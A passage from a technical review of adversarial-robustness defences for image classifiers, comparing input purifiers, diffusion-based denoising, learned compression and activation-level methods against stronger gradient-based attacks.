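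Combining transformations takes more computation. The best combination for one of the CIFAR-10 networks used the original, a flip, three crops and three flipped crops, which required eight passes through the network for each answer. Using only the original and a flip required two passes and gave 1.7 of the 2.4 points gained. Pérez and colleagues report the best combination they found for each network, which may make the gains look slightly larger than if they had chosen a combination in advance. Even so, all ten CIFAR networks improved.

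### DRIFT and filters that disagree

DRIFT, the defence that Guesmi and Shafique proposed, tries to make the disagreement as large as possible. It places four small filters in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each pass. The filters are learned, but the protection depends on the random choice. Training rewards correct answers on clean images and on PGD examples made against the classifier alone. It also penalises what Guesmi and Shafique call gradient consensus, the squared cosine similarity between the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ that an attacker would get through two filters:

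Γ = (gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖))².

Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT kept between 48% and 57% accuracy on four classifiers under PGD with EOT at a budget of 4/255, with clean accuracy between 80% and 85%. In the same tests, accuracy fell to 0% with JPEG and to between 0% and 11% with BaRT. Without the penalties on gradient consensus, DRIFT's accuracy fell below 10% on every classifier, so nearly all of its measured robustness comes from making the gradients disagree.

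That could mean that few perturbations fool all the filters, or that the attack has trouble finding them. The main tests use 5 random draws per step, while *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as typical and argues that a fair test needs enough draws to approximate the average answer. When Guesmi and Shafique used more draws for ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 57.6% with 5 draws to 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. There are only four filters, so an attacker could run them all and compute the average exactly, but Guesmi and Shafique don't report such an attack.

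They also report higher accuracies, up to 64%, under an attack that adds BPDA. The lower figures, from the attack without BPDA, are the relevant ones because the filters already have exact gradients, and BPDA weakens the attack by replacing them with approximate ones.

Their theorem limits how well a perturbation made for one filter transfers to the others, but it doesn't cover a perturbation made for all four at once. If the four gradients are at right angles, the formula for averages gives their average a length of G/2, so an attacker would need roughly twice the perturbation. DRIFT at 4/255 should then do about as well as a single filter at 2/255. Ordinary networks keep little accuracy even at 2/255. The CIFAR-100 network above, for example, keeps 0.7%. The estimate is rough, since networks aren't linear and the filters may also shorten the gradients, but it makes an accuracy near 50%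 surprising.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking by comparing the gradient with the measured change in loss along random directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the gradient's median length was 1.67 and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so the slope along a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528 = 0.004. The differences are as large as the slopes, so this check can't rule out masking.

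All these figures come from DRIFT's designers, and no one else seems to have tested it yet. A convincing test would average over all four filters at every step and run for far more than the original tests' 40 steps, since the attack on tuned random transformations needed more than a thousand.

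## Do learned input transformations work better?

Unlike most hand-designed filters, learned input transformations keep some robustness against attacks that account for them. But they protect less than adversarial training and take longer to run. Researchers also disagree about how to measure their robustness, because the best-studied ones add random noise that an attacker may or may not know.

### Moving an image back among natural ones

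Natural images occupy only a tiny part of input space, since random colour values almost never form a photograph. Purification assumes that a perturbation moves an image slightly out of this part, to where the classifier had no training examples. A generative model, which learns from data what natural images look like, can then move the image back before an unchanged classifier labels it. Unlike rounding, which treats speckles the same everywhere, a generative model can learn that they are plausible on a bird's egg but not in a clear sky.

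In 2017, Meng and Chen proposed MagNet, which passes the image through an autoencoder trained on clean images. Carlini and Wagner defeated it the same year. In 2018, Song and colleagues proposed PixelDefend, which uses a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. PixelDefend adjusts the image within a small range to make it more probable under this model.

Defense-GAN, also from 2018, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa searched for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gave the classifier G(z) instead of the input x, so it received only pictures that G could produce. Athalye and colleagues attacked both purifiers in 2018, leaving PixelDefend with 9% accuracy and Defense-GAN with 55%.

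### Add noise, denoise, classify

Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The network learns to predict the random noise mixed into its training pictures. DiffPure applies this model in three steps.

1. Mix the image with noise, x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. Here ε is a list of random numbers, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at t = 100 out of 1,000, when ᾱ_t is about 0.9.
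2. Remove the noise in 100 small steps. At each step, the network ε_θ estimates the noise in the current image, and the update subtracts a little of it:
 x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t z.
 Each α_t is slightly below 1, ᾱ_t is the product of the first t of them, and the last term adds a little fresh noise z.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed images become more alike as noise is added to both. A good denoiser should therefore produce a natural image from a perturbed one that has had noise added. But noise also erases the picture's content, and with too much of it the denoiser may turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so the amount of noise has to balance removing the perturbation against preserving the content.

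The noise in step 1 is too weak to hide the perturbation by itself. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) found that PGD perturbations of CIFAR-10 images had an L2 length of about 1.08. After DiffPure added its noise, the images were an L2 distance of about 9.0 from the clean ones. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so its typical size along any single direction is only 9.0/√3,072 = 0.16. The perturbation is nearly seven times as large along its own direction, so most of the protection has to come from the denoising.

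### What happened when others attacked DiffPure

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier that had not been adversarially trained. They reported 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

The weak point of that test was its inexact gradients, which were used to save memory. An exact gradient has to pass through all 100 denoising steps, and the usual method stores every intermediate value of every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory and estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time.

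*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recommended PGD with EOT and gradients taken through the purifier itself. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%. Li, Sun and colleagues measured 45.83% in *ADBM* (2025), which proposes a competing purifier.

The most thorough attack so far comes from Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They store only the image and the noise between denoising steps. On the way back, they recompute one step at a time and apply the chain rule,

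∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t.

This gives the exact gradient, and GPU memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the calculation takes about twice as long. The attacks ran for 100 steps, with 20 random draws per step, on 510 CIFAR-10 images and a WideResNet-28-10.

Because answers vary from run to run, they also changed how robust accuracy is measured. They saved each attacked image, purified it 50 times and averaged the classifier's scores. In one experiment with 60 images, robust accuracy over three trials ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, but only from 55% to 58% with 50.

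| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Lee and Kim's attack, 50 runs averaged | 50.59% |
| Du and colleagues | AutoAttack's version of PGD with EOT, exact gradients, single run | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | The same, 50 runs averaged | 42.75% |
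| Du and colleagues | Ordinary PGD with EOT, exact gradients, 50 runs averaged | 41.76% |

Du and colleagues ran both attacks on the same images. Lee and Kim's attack left 50.59% and the exact-gradient attack left 41.76%, probably because Lee and Kim's attack uses a shortened denoising process to save memory. The drop from 46.84% to 42.75% is not good evidence that exact gradients make the attack stronger, because the scoring rule also changed and the sampling error with 510 images is about 4 points in either direction.

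The drop from 70.64% is too large to be sampling error. When Du and colleagues combined PGD with approximate gradients from the adjoint method on 100 images and averaged 50 runs, accuracy fell only from 93.33% to 91.67%. BPDA was little more effective, lowering accuracy to 86.08%. When computing gradients, it replaces the network with a function that returns its input unchanged, which is a poor approximation of a network that regenerates the image.

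Random defences can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The published accuracy under DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran it and purified the attacked images 50 more times, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against stopping an attack at the first wrong answer, because that answer may have been due to chance.

Attacks with exact gradients did far more damage to another kind of purifier. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes one that takes 1,500 small random steps towards images with low "energy", a score that a network learns to make low for natural images. Each step follows the gradient of the energy, so an attacker who differentiates through the step needs the energy's second derivative. The original network is built from straight-line pieces, so that derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack is no better than BPDA.

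Du and colleagues therefore retrained the network with a smooth activation function. The smooth version kept 49.80% accuracy when attacked with BPDA, but only 6.08% when attacked with exact gradients. The original network's designers also tested it with BPDA and reported 54.9% accuracy. No one has shown that the original's accuracy would fall as far, but BPDA greatly overestimated the robustness of the smooth version.

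### Purified images end up farther away

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved perturbed images further from the clean ones, whereas removing the perturbation should have brought them closer. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. A measure of visible similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796, so these increases aren't just the result of a harmless shift of the picture by a pixel.

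Random noise gave almost the same result. DiffPure brought images closer to the originals only when the noise was much larger than the usual budget. For example, with random noise of up to 128/255 per value, DiffPure reduced the distance from 16.1 to 9.3.

A weaker explanation is that purified images resemble natural images in general, even if they don't match the particular originals. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on a variant of DiffPure that denoises images without first adding noise. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through the activations of a trained network and is lower when the collections are more alike. From 20 to 150 steps, the variant's FID rose from 0.150 to 0.201, so the purified images became less like clean ones. Yet its robust accuracy, measured with known random draws, rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

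For the classifier, a clean image and its perturbed version can both move a long way during purification, as long as they end up close to each other. To separate this effect from the noise, Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random draws so that DiffPure gave one output for each input. They surrounded each image with randomly perturbed copies at an average distance of 1.004. After purification with the same draws, the copies were 0.241 from their common centre. When the draws varied, the distance was 3.282.

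DiffPure moves neighbouring images closer together, but its random draws spread them out. Measured by variance, the draws changed the output about 170 times as much as the perturbations did, so it matters whether an attacker knows the draws.

### May an attacker know the random draws?

Yuezhang and Wei argue that the attack and the evaluation should use the same random draws. DiffPure uses a single draw for each answer, so they regard EOT as a transfer attack, which finds a perturbation for the average network and tries it on a particular one.

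Their measurements support this description. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. When they made perturbations for one set and tested them with another, accuracy was 77.4%. Using EOT with 15 draws increased similarity with the best known perturbation for the test draws, but only to 0.17.

Fragile regions are broad but cover few directions, so a perturbation's direction matters. On the undefended classifier, Yuezhang and Wei gradually turned random perturbations of constant length towards an adversarial one. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn. An attack slightly off the adversarial direction may still work, but one with a similarity of 0.17 to that direction usually won't.

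With known draws, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. On 200 ImageNet images, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attack used BPDA because exact gradients required too much computation, so the true accuracy under attack may be below 29.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same kind of test and measured 16.8% on CIFAR-10.

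Du and colleagues define robustness differently. They treat the defended classifier as the average over all possible draws,

F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

and count an attack as successful only if it changes the answer of this average, which they approximate with 50 runs. The attacker knows how the purifier generates its noise but not which noise it will generate. EOT is then a direct attack, because the average it targets is also the classifier under test.

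The two rules can disagree completely. Suppose a purifier has three equally likely draws, and for each of them a different perturbation fools the classifier. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, so robust accuracy is 0%. One who has to choose the perturbation beforehand succeeds a third of the time, so it is 67%. A classifier that takes a majority vote over all three draws is never wrong, so it is 100%. In general, if C(δ, r) is 1 when the answer is right for perturbation δ and draw r, and 0 otherwise, then

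E_r[min over δ of C(δ, r)] ≤ min over δ of E_r[C(δ, r)].

On the left, the attacker chooses δ after seeing the draw, and on the right before. Knowing the draws can only help.

Yuezhang and Wei attribute the gap to gradient masking caused by randomness. But in the three-draw example, even a perfect search would fail two times out of three if the attacker didn't know the draw, so some of the gap can be real protection against such an attacker.

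Whether to assume that an attacker knows the purifier's random draws depends on how the purifier is run. The attacker can't know them if a server generates fresh noise after receiving the image, but may well know them if a program reuses a fixed seed to make its answers repeatable. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly doesn't need to know the draws, because a perturbation that works on 30% of them will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

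The size of the gap is also uncertain. The starting figure of 71.9% comes from PGD without averaging, and EOT lowered it to 59.3%. Du and colleagues attacked a similar purifier with more steps and more draws and measured 40.20% on single runs. They used different images and a different diffusion model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowing the draws may lower accuracy by closer to 15 or 20 points than 48.

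Fixing the random draws is still the better way to study what the denoiser contributes. The attack's gradients then have no noise, so the attack is less likely to miss adversarial examples.

### More shrinkage, more robustness

With the draws r fixed, we can measure how much the purifier T_r shrinks a small perturbation:

c = ‖T_r(x + δ) − T_r(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

A c of 1 means no shrinkage, and smaller values mean more shrinkage. Yuezhang and Wei call c the compression rate and average it over random perturbations of the same size as the attack. They compared DiffPure's standard procedure with the denoise-only variant and with a variant that adds no fresh noise during denoising.

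| Compression rate c | Variant | Denoising steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | No fresh noise | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.552 | Standard | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.461 | Denoise only | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.364 | No fresh noise | 50 | 2.2% |
| 0.299 | Standard | 50 | 8.6% |
| 0.281 | No fresh noise | 100 | 10.9% |
| 0.248 | Denoise only | 50 | 18.5% |
| 0.241 | No fresh noise | 150 | 15.6% |
| 0.231 | Standard | 100 | 23.7% |
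| 0.201 | Standard | 150 | 35.3% |
| 0.195 | Denoise only | 100 | 34.9% |
| 0.177 | Denoise only | 150 | 43.0% |

All three variants follow nearly the same curve of robust accuracy against compression rate. For example, the standard procedure with 150 steps has a compression rate of 0.201 and a robust accuracy of 35.3%, while the denoise-only variant with 100 steps has a compression rate of 0.195 and a robust accuracy of 34.9%.

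By the margin rule, shrinking perturbations helps only if the margins shrink less. With the standard 100 steps, the purifier lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 85.8%, so most images kept a positive margin. It also shrank perturbations to 0.231 of their size, which turns 8/255 into about 1.8/255. The defended classifier at 8/255 should then behave roughly like the bare classifier at 1.8/255.

Yuezhang and Wei tested this by measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the bare classifier on each image. They used these measurements and c to predict robust accuracy. For the standard procedure, they predicted 27.8%, and the measured value was 23.7%. For the variant without fresh noise, they predicted 10.2%, and the measured value was 10.9%. The denoise-only prediction of 45.3% was too high compared with the measured 34.9%, probably because c is an average over random perturbations, while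 an attacker looks for directions in which the purifier shrinks perturbations less.

Their mathematical analysis explains which directions those are. A diffusion model approximately learns the score, the direction in which the probability of an image rises fastest. Suppose the images form a bell-shaped cloud with variance σ² along some direction. A step of size h along the score multiplies any deviation in that direction by

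1 − h/σ².

With h = 0.001 and 100 steps, 90% of a perturbation remains if the images vary a lot along the direction (σ = 1), but less than 0.01% remains if they vary little (σ = 0.1).

A purifier therefore removes changes that are rare among natural images and keeps common ones. This is a gentler version of PCA filtering in which the diffusion model can use different directions for each image. It also has the same limitation, because training a purifier to reproduce natural images doesn't teach it to remove the fragile but informative patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. An attacker can probably still use those patterns.

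### Compression that invents plausible detail

Diffusion models aren't the only learned transformations. In learned image compression, an encoder network reduces the image to a short code and a decoder network rebuilds it. The designers train both to minimise

(size of the code) + λ · (distortion) − β · (realism).

Distortion is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Realism is how closely the distribution of rebuilt images matches that of natural images. If the code is too small to store the texture of leaves, a decoder trained for low distortion produces a green blur, while one trained for realism generates plausible leaves.

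In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue that realism makes these defences hard to attack. They placed several compression models in front of a ResNet-50 and tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One model, MRIC, has an adjustable realism setting. At 8/255, its accuracy was 21.1% with high realism and 12.2% with low realism, compared with 0.24% for JPEG.

The JPEG figure isn't comparable with the other two because it comes from an attack that was not used on MRIC. That attack trains a separate network to imitate the compression and uses that network's gradients. When Räber and colleagues attacked each system using its own gradients, JPEG kept 5.19% and MRIC kept 12.20% or 21.98%, depending on the realism setting. MRIC still did better, but by a smaller factor.

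Most of their attacks ran for only ten PGD steps. They ran longer attacks on CRDR, another model with adjustable realism, using 5,000 images.

| PGD steps at 8/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The high-realism model loses nearly three quarters of its measured robustness between 10 and 400 steps, and its accuracy is still falling at 400. If MRIC lost accuracy in the same proportion, it would drop from 21.1% to about 6%.

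Räber and colleagues deny that the robustness comes from gradient masking. They point out that CRDR's accuracy falls almost to zero at an attack budget of 16/255, and that raising the realism doesn't make the loss surface rougher. Both observations are evidence against gradient masking, but they don't rule it out. An attack can succeed at a large budget and still miss many adversarial examples at a smaller one. The loss surface's spread is also about six times that of the undefended classifier at both realism settings.

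One of the paper's own attacks also suggests some gradient masking. The attack uses gradients from the same model at a different realism setting, and it lowered high-realism CRDR's accuracy at 8/255 from 23.92% to 21.18%. Gradients from another setting shouldn't work better than the true gradients if the true gradients are reliable.

The comparison between high and low realism is more convincing, since both settings faced the same attacks. After 400 steps at 4/255, CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. Part of this advantage comes from better clean accuracy (62.0% compared with 46.1%), because the classifier is more accurate on images with invented leaves than on images with green blur. But high realism also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

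It's less clear that realism itself is the cause. The denoise-only variant of DiffPure became more robust as its images became less like natural ones, at least by FID. Higher realism might also change how much CRDR shrinks perturbations. Measuring the compression rate at each realism setting would help separate these explanations.

### A 2026 purifier with more noise

In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add much more noise than DiffPure does. To keep the picture recognisable, they correct the denoising so that the result is neither too close to the original input nor too far from it. They argue that a perturbed image usually lies near a decision boundary, so a result very close to it is likely to have the wrong label. They also add extra noise during the denoising.

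The paper reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the best earlier purifier in its comparison. It also describes this as a record for adversarial training, which can't be true of all adversarially trained networks because the best published figure is 71.0%.

The choice of attack is a bigger concern because AutoAttack works poorly on networks with random steps, as Sitawarin and colleagues found with their random transformations. Nguyen and colleagues state that their method doesn't rely on gradient obfuscation, but they also conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". If the gain comes mainly from this effect, it could disappear under a better attack.

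A better test is feasible because NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so exact gradients fit in memory more easily than with DiffPure. An evaluator could average many draws at each attack step and score every image over 50 runs, as Du and colleagues did. Repeating the test with noise draws the attacker knows would show how much of the 44.23% depends on keeping the noise secret. Until these tests are run, 44.23% is best read as a loose upper limit.

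### Cost and accuracy compared with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with 50 averaged runs has 93.33% clean accuracy and 42.75% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has almost the same clean accuracy (93.68%) but much higher robust accuracy (73.71%). That network is also much larger than a WideResNet-28-10 and had far more training images. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues is closer to DiffPure in robustness, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is only 87.3%.

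The ImageNet results are worse. At 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, compared with the 40.93% Nie and colleagues reported. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so the sampling error is about 8 points either way. Räber and colleagues list an adversarially trained network from 2019 with 33.20% robust accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy is 62.42%, compared with 77% for DiffPure in Du and colleagues' test.

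A purifier needs no change to the classifier, but it makes every answer slower, whereas adversarial training adds a lot of computation during training and none afterwards. On an H100, a fast data-centre chip, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for a purifier by Lee and Kim that repeats the process eight times. NADD took 1.08 seconds. Averaging 50 runs, as in the most stable tests, would multiply these times by 50.

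Learned compression is much faster. On an older graphics card, Räber and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to pass 100 images through CRDR and 0.5 seconds to classify them, so classification takes about four times as long with the defence. CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 was 35.88% under their ten-step attack and 19.22% under their 400-step attack. They describe its robustness as comparable to that of diffusion models, based on the ten-step result.

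A purifier's main practical advantage is that its designer doesn't have to choose a norm in advance. The DiffPure model that kept about 42% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 kept 77.65% at an L2 budget of 0.5, without retraining. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a network for that L2 budget, and it kept 70.9% accuracy, though under a different attack.

The purifier needs training images like those the classifier will see. Du and colleagues purified a CIFAR-10 classifier's inputs using diffusion models trained on different datasets. Robust accuracy was 37.89% with a model trained on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about the same as with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 7.65% with a model trained on photographs of food.

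Räber and colleagues also tested a purifier as an addition to adversarial training. They placed high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading networks from RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

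## Does changing the internal activations help?

Operations on activations have done little to make ordinarily trained image classifiers robust at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Those reported to give large gains either failed under better attacks or were tested only at much smaller budgets. Some seem to add a few points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks. The best-known of these gains, from MeanSparse, disappears on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the attacker uses a substitute gradient.

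The attacker still perturbs the image, so the early layers may enlarge the perturbation before an internal transformation T can remove any of it. But T works on activations that describe edges, textures and shapes, so it can treat these features differently from single pixels.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Most networks pass each activation through a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced this function with a rule that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. k was a fixed share of the layer, and the paper's strongest results came from keeping 10%.

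Suppose k is 1 and a layer holds the values 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0. The next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a perturbation raises the second value to 3.1, the next layer receives 0, 3.1 and 0, so a change of 0.2 switches one input off and another on. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small perturbation very probably changes which activations are kept. The output therefore jumps at densely packed points in input space. It jumps much more rarely as the weights change, so the network can still be trained.

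By the margin rule, such jumps should make a network more fragile. But Xiao and colleagues wanted to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", not to lower the network's sensitivity. They argued that BPDA would fail because the errors of any smooth substitute would build up from layer to layer. They also claimed better resistance to black-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* notes that, if this were true, theirs would be the first defence whose gradient masking worked against both white-box and black-box attacks.

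Tramèr and colleagues tested the released ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The claimed accuracy was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss swung wildly and the attack found adversarial examples only by chance. Along a random direction, the margin stayed flat, jumped and stayed flat again within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range, so a gradient computed on one flat stretch gives no information about the margin beyond it.

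They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack takes a lot of computation, at two million gradients per image, but it uses only ordinary gradients.

The second figure is more damaging. Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained without this rule, still keeps 44%, so adding the rule made adversarial training far less effective.

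The original tests had warning signs. They used attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and their only black-box attack used transferred examples. Two of the attacks minimised L2 distance although the budget was set in L∞, so accuracy should have been much higher under them than under the L∞ attacks, but the difference was often only a few points.

### Deleting activations at random

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) builds on an idea from game theory, that a player facing an informed opponent often does best by choosing at random. The method deletes a random set of activations on every pass but is more likely to keep large ones, and it needs no retraining.

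For a layer with activations h₁, …, h_n, the method draws r times, with replacement, from the probabilities

p_j = |h_j| / Σ|h_k|.

It keeps every activation drawn at least once, divides it by its chance of surviving, and sets the others to zero. The chance of surviving is 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, where p_j is the activation's chance of being picked on each draw and r is the number of draws. For example, with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest has a 40% chance on each draw, so it survives 87% of the time and then becomes 4.6. The smallest survives 34% of the time and then becomes 2.9.

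This rescaling keeps the average of every activation at its original value. Dhillon and colleagues give this as the reason clean accuracy survives without retraining, but it is also the method's weakness. If the network were linear, its average answer over all draws would equal the unprotected network's answer, with the same adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues used this property to attack the method by averaging gradients over the draws, which brought accuracy below 10%.

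Dhillon and colleagues had also averaged gradients, but most of their attacks took only one step. They also added pruning to an adversarially trained network, which raised accuracy by 7.8 points for perturbations of 16 levels and 7.9 points for 32 levels, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%. However, only a fifth of that network's training images were perturbed, by at most two levels, so the gain is weak evidence of what pruning would add to a network trained with PGD at the perturbation sizes used in the test.

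Dropout, a standard training method that deletes activations with equal probability, gave no such gain even when Dhillon and colleagues left it on during the attack. They suspect that training with dropout teaches the network to give similar answers whichever activations are missing. Gao and colleagues later described the same trade-off for random input transformations.

### Averaging similar activations

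Feature denoising, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the observation that a perturbation too faint to notice in a picture can produce strong, scattered activity in the network's internal maps. Their best version borrows non-local means, a filter from photo editing. At each position i of an activation map, it computes

y_i = (1/C) Σ_j w(x_i, x_j) · x_j,

where x_j is the activation at position j, the weight w is larger when x_i and x_j are similar, and C is the sum of the weights. A patch of fur is thus averaged with other patches of fur, even at the far side of the picture. The block then passes the result through a small trainable layer and adds it to the original activations, so the network can learn how much denoising to use.

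Xie and colleagues designed these blocks for adversarial training and tested them on ImageNet. Against perturbations of up to 16/255, their largest network kept 55.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. Under 2,000 steps, it kept 42.6%. Most of the improvement over the earlier method came from adversarial training on a very large scale. The blocks added roughly three percentage points over the same network without them.

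The attacks were targeted, so the attacker had to make the network output a particular wrong label, chosen at random. Getting a network to label a terrier as a specific kind of lorry is harder than getting it to choose any other breed of dog, so these accuracies would be lower if any wrong label counted as a successful attack. But both networks faced the same attack, and the filter is smooth, so the three-point difference is more credible than the claims for k-winners-take-all.

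### How MeanSparse works

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) also build on adversarial training, but they don't change the trained weights. They suspected that adversarial training shrinks fragile features without removing them, leaving small variations around the average of each channel (the activations that one filter produces across the picture). MeanSparse removes those variations.

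1. Pass the training set through the network once, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel just before each activation function.
2. Choose a number α, the same for the whole network.
3. From then on, replace an activation a with μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and leave it alone otherwise.

If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and α is 0.25, then the threshold is 0.5. Every value from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore becomes 1.0.

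| Activation | Perturbed to | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 becomes 0 |
| 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 stays 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 becomes 0.7 |

The last row is the rounding problem again, because a value that leaves the flat zone jumps. How far the two effects cancel depends on where the values lie. If a perturbation shifts all the values in a channel by the same small amount, the output shifts on average by

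1 − s + 2α·p(α)

times that amount, where s is the share of values in the flat zone and p(α) is the density of values at its edge, measured in standard deviations. For a bell curve and α = 0.25, s is 0.197 and the last term is 0.193. The average shift therefore shrinks by only 0.4%. MeanSparse can do more than this if a channel's values pile up more sharply at the mean than a bell curve does. It can also help if the variations near the mean matter more to an attacker than their size suggests, as Amini and colleagues believe.

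Their argument for the second possibility comes from information theory, in which a common value carries less information than a rare one. Information in this sense measures how surprising a value is, which is different from how well it separates cats from dogs. One of their own experiments also suggests that the flat zone doesn't need to be centred on the mean. They compared a zone around zero with one around the mean at the same α, and the zone around zero gave more robustness but less clean accuracy. At nearly the same clean accuracy, the difference in robustness almost vanishes. A zone around zero with α = 0.15 gave 84.30% clean and 50.26% robust accuracy, and a zone around the mean with α = 0.20 gave 84.32% and 50.37%.

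### The gains and the choice of α

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28% and that of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 44.78%. It also raised the accuracy of Swin-L, a leading ImageNet network, from 59.56% to 62.12%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points in each case. Under the L2 norm, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.97% to 87.28%. The method requires very little computation. Its single pass over the training set took under two minutes for CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half for ImageNet.

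The flat zone has no slope with respect to α, so gradient descent can't set α. Amini and colleagues instead tried a range of values and looked for the value with the highest robust accuracy that left clean accuracy nearly intact. The figures below are for two RaWideResNet networks attacked with the AutoAttack version of PGD that uses the ordinary loss.

| α | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10 training images, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
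|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No MeanSparse | 93.27% | 73.87% | 93.44% | 73.58% | 52.24% |
| 0.15 | 93.27% | 74.40% | 93.69% | 73.24% | 53.38% |
| 0.20 | 93.26% | 74.52% | 93.75% | 73.28% | 53.78% |
| 0.25 | 93.24% | 74.74% | 93.71% | 72.82% | 53.92% |
| 0.30 | 93.17% | 74.63% | 93.49% | 72.36% | 53.86% |
| 0.40 | 92.88% | 73.90% | 92.48% | 69.90% | 51.68% |
| 0.50 | 92.37% | 72.37% | 89.76% | 61.78% | 43.06% |

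Choosing α on the test images would inflate the accuracy. The clean accuracy reported for the finished CIFAR-10 network, 93.24%, matches α = 0.25, which is best on the test images, while α = 0.20 is best on the training images. The two values differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, so this choice can't explain the whole gain.

MeanSparse barely helps without adversarial training, which Amini and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. It raised an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.4% at a budget of 1/255 with α = 0.35, and from 4.9% to 14.5% at 2/255. At 4/255, accuracy was 0.03%.

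### Does the flat zone mask gradients?

The gradient is zero inside the flat zone. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients and could explain the improvement under white-box attacks. They report two further tests, both on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

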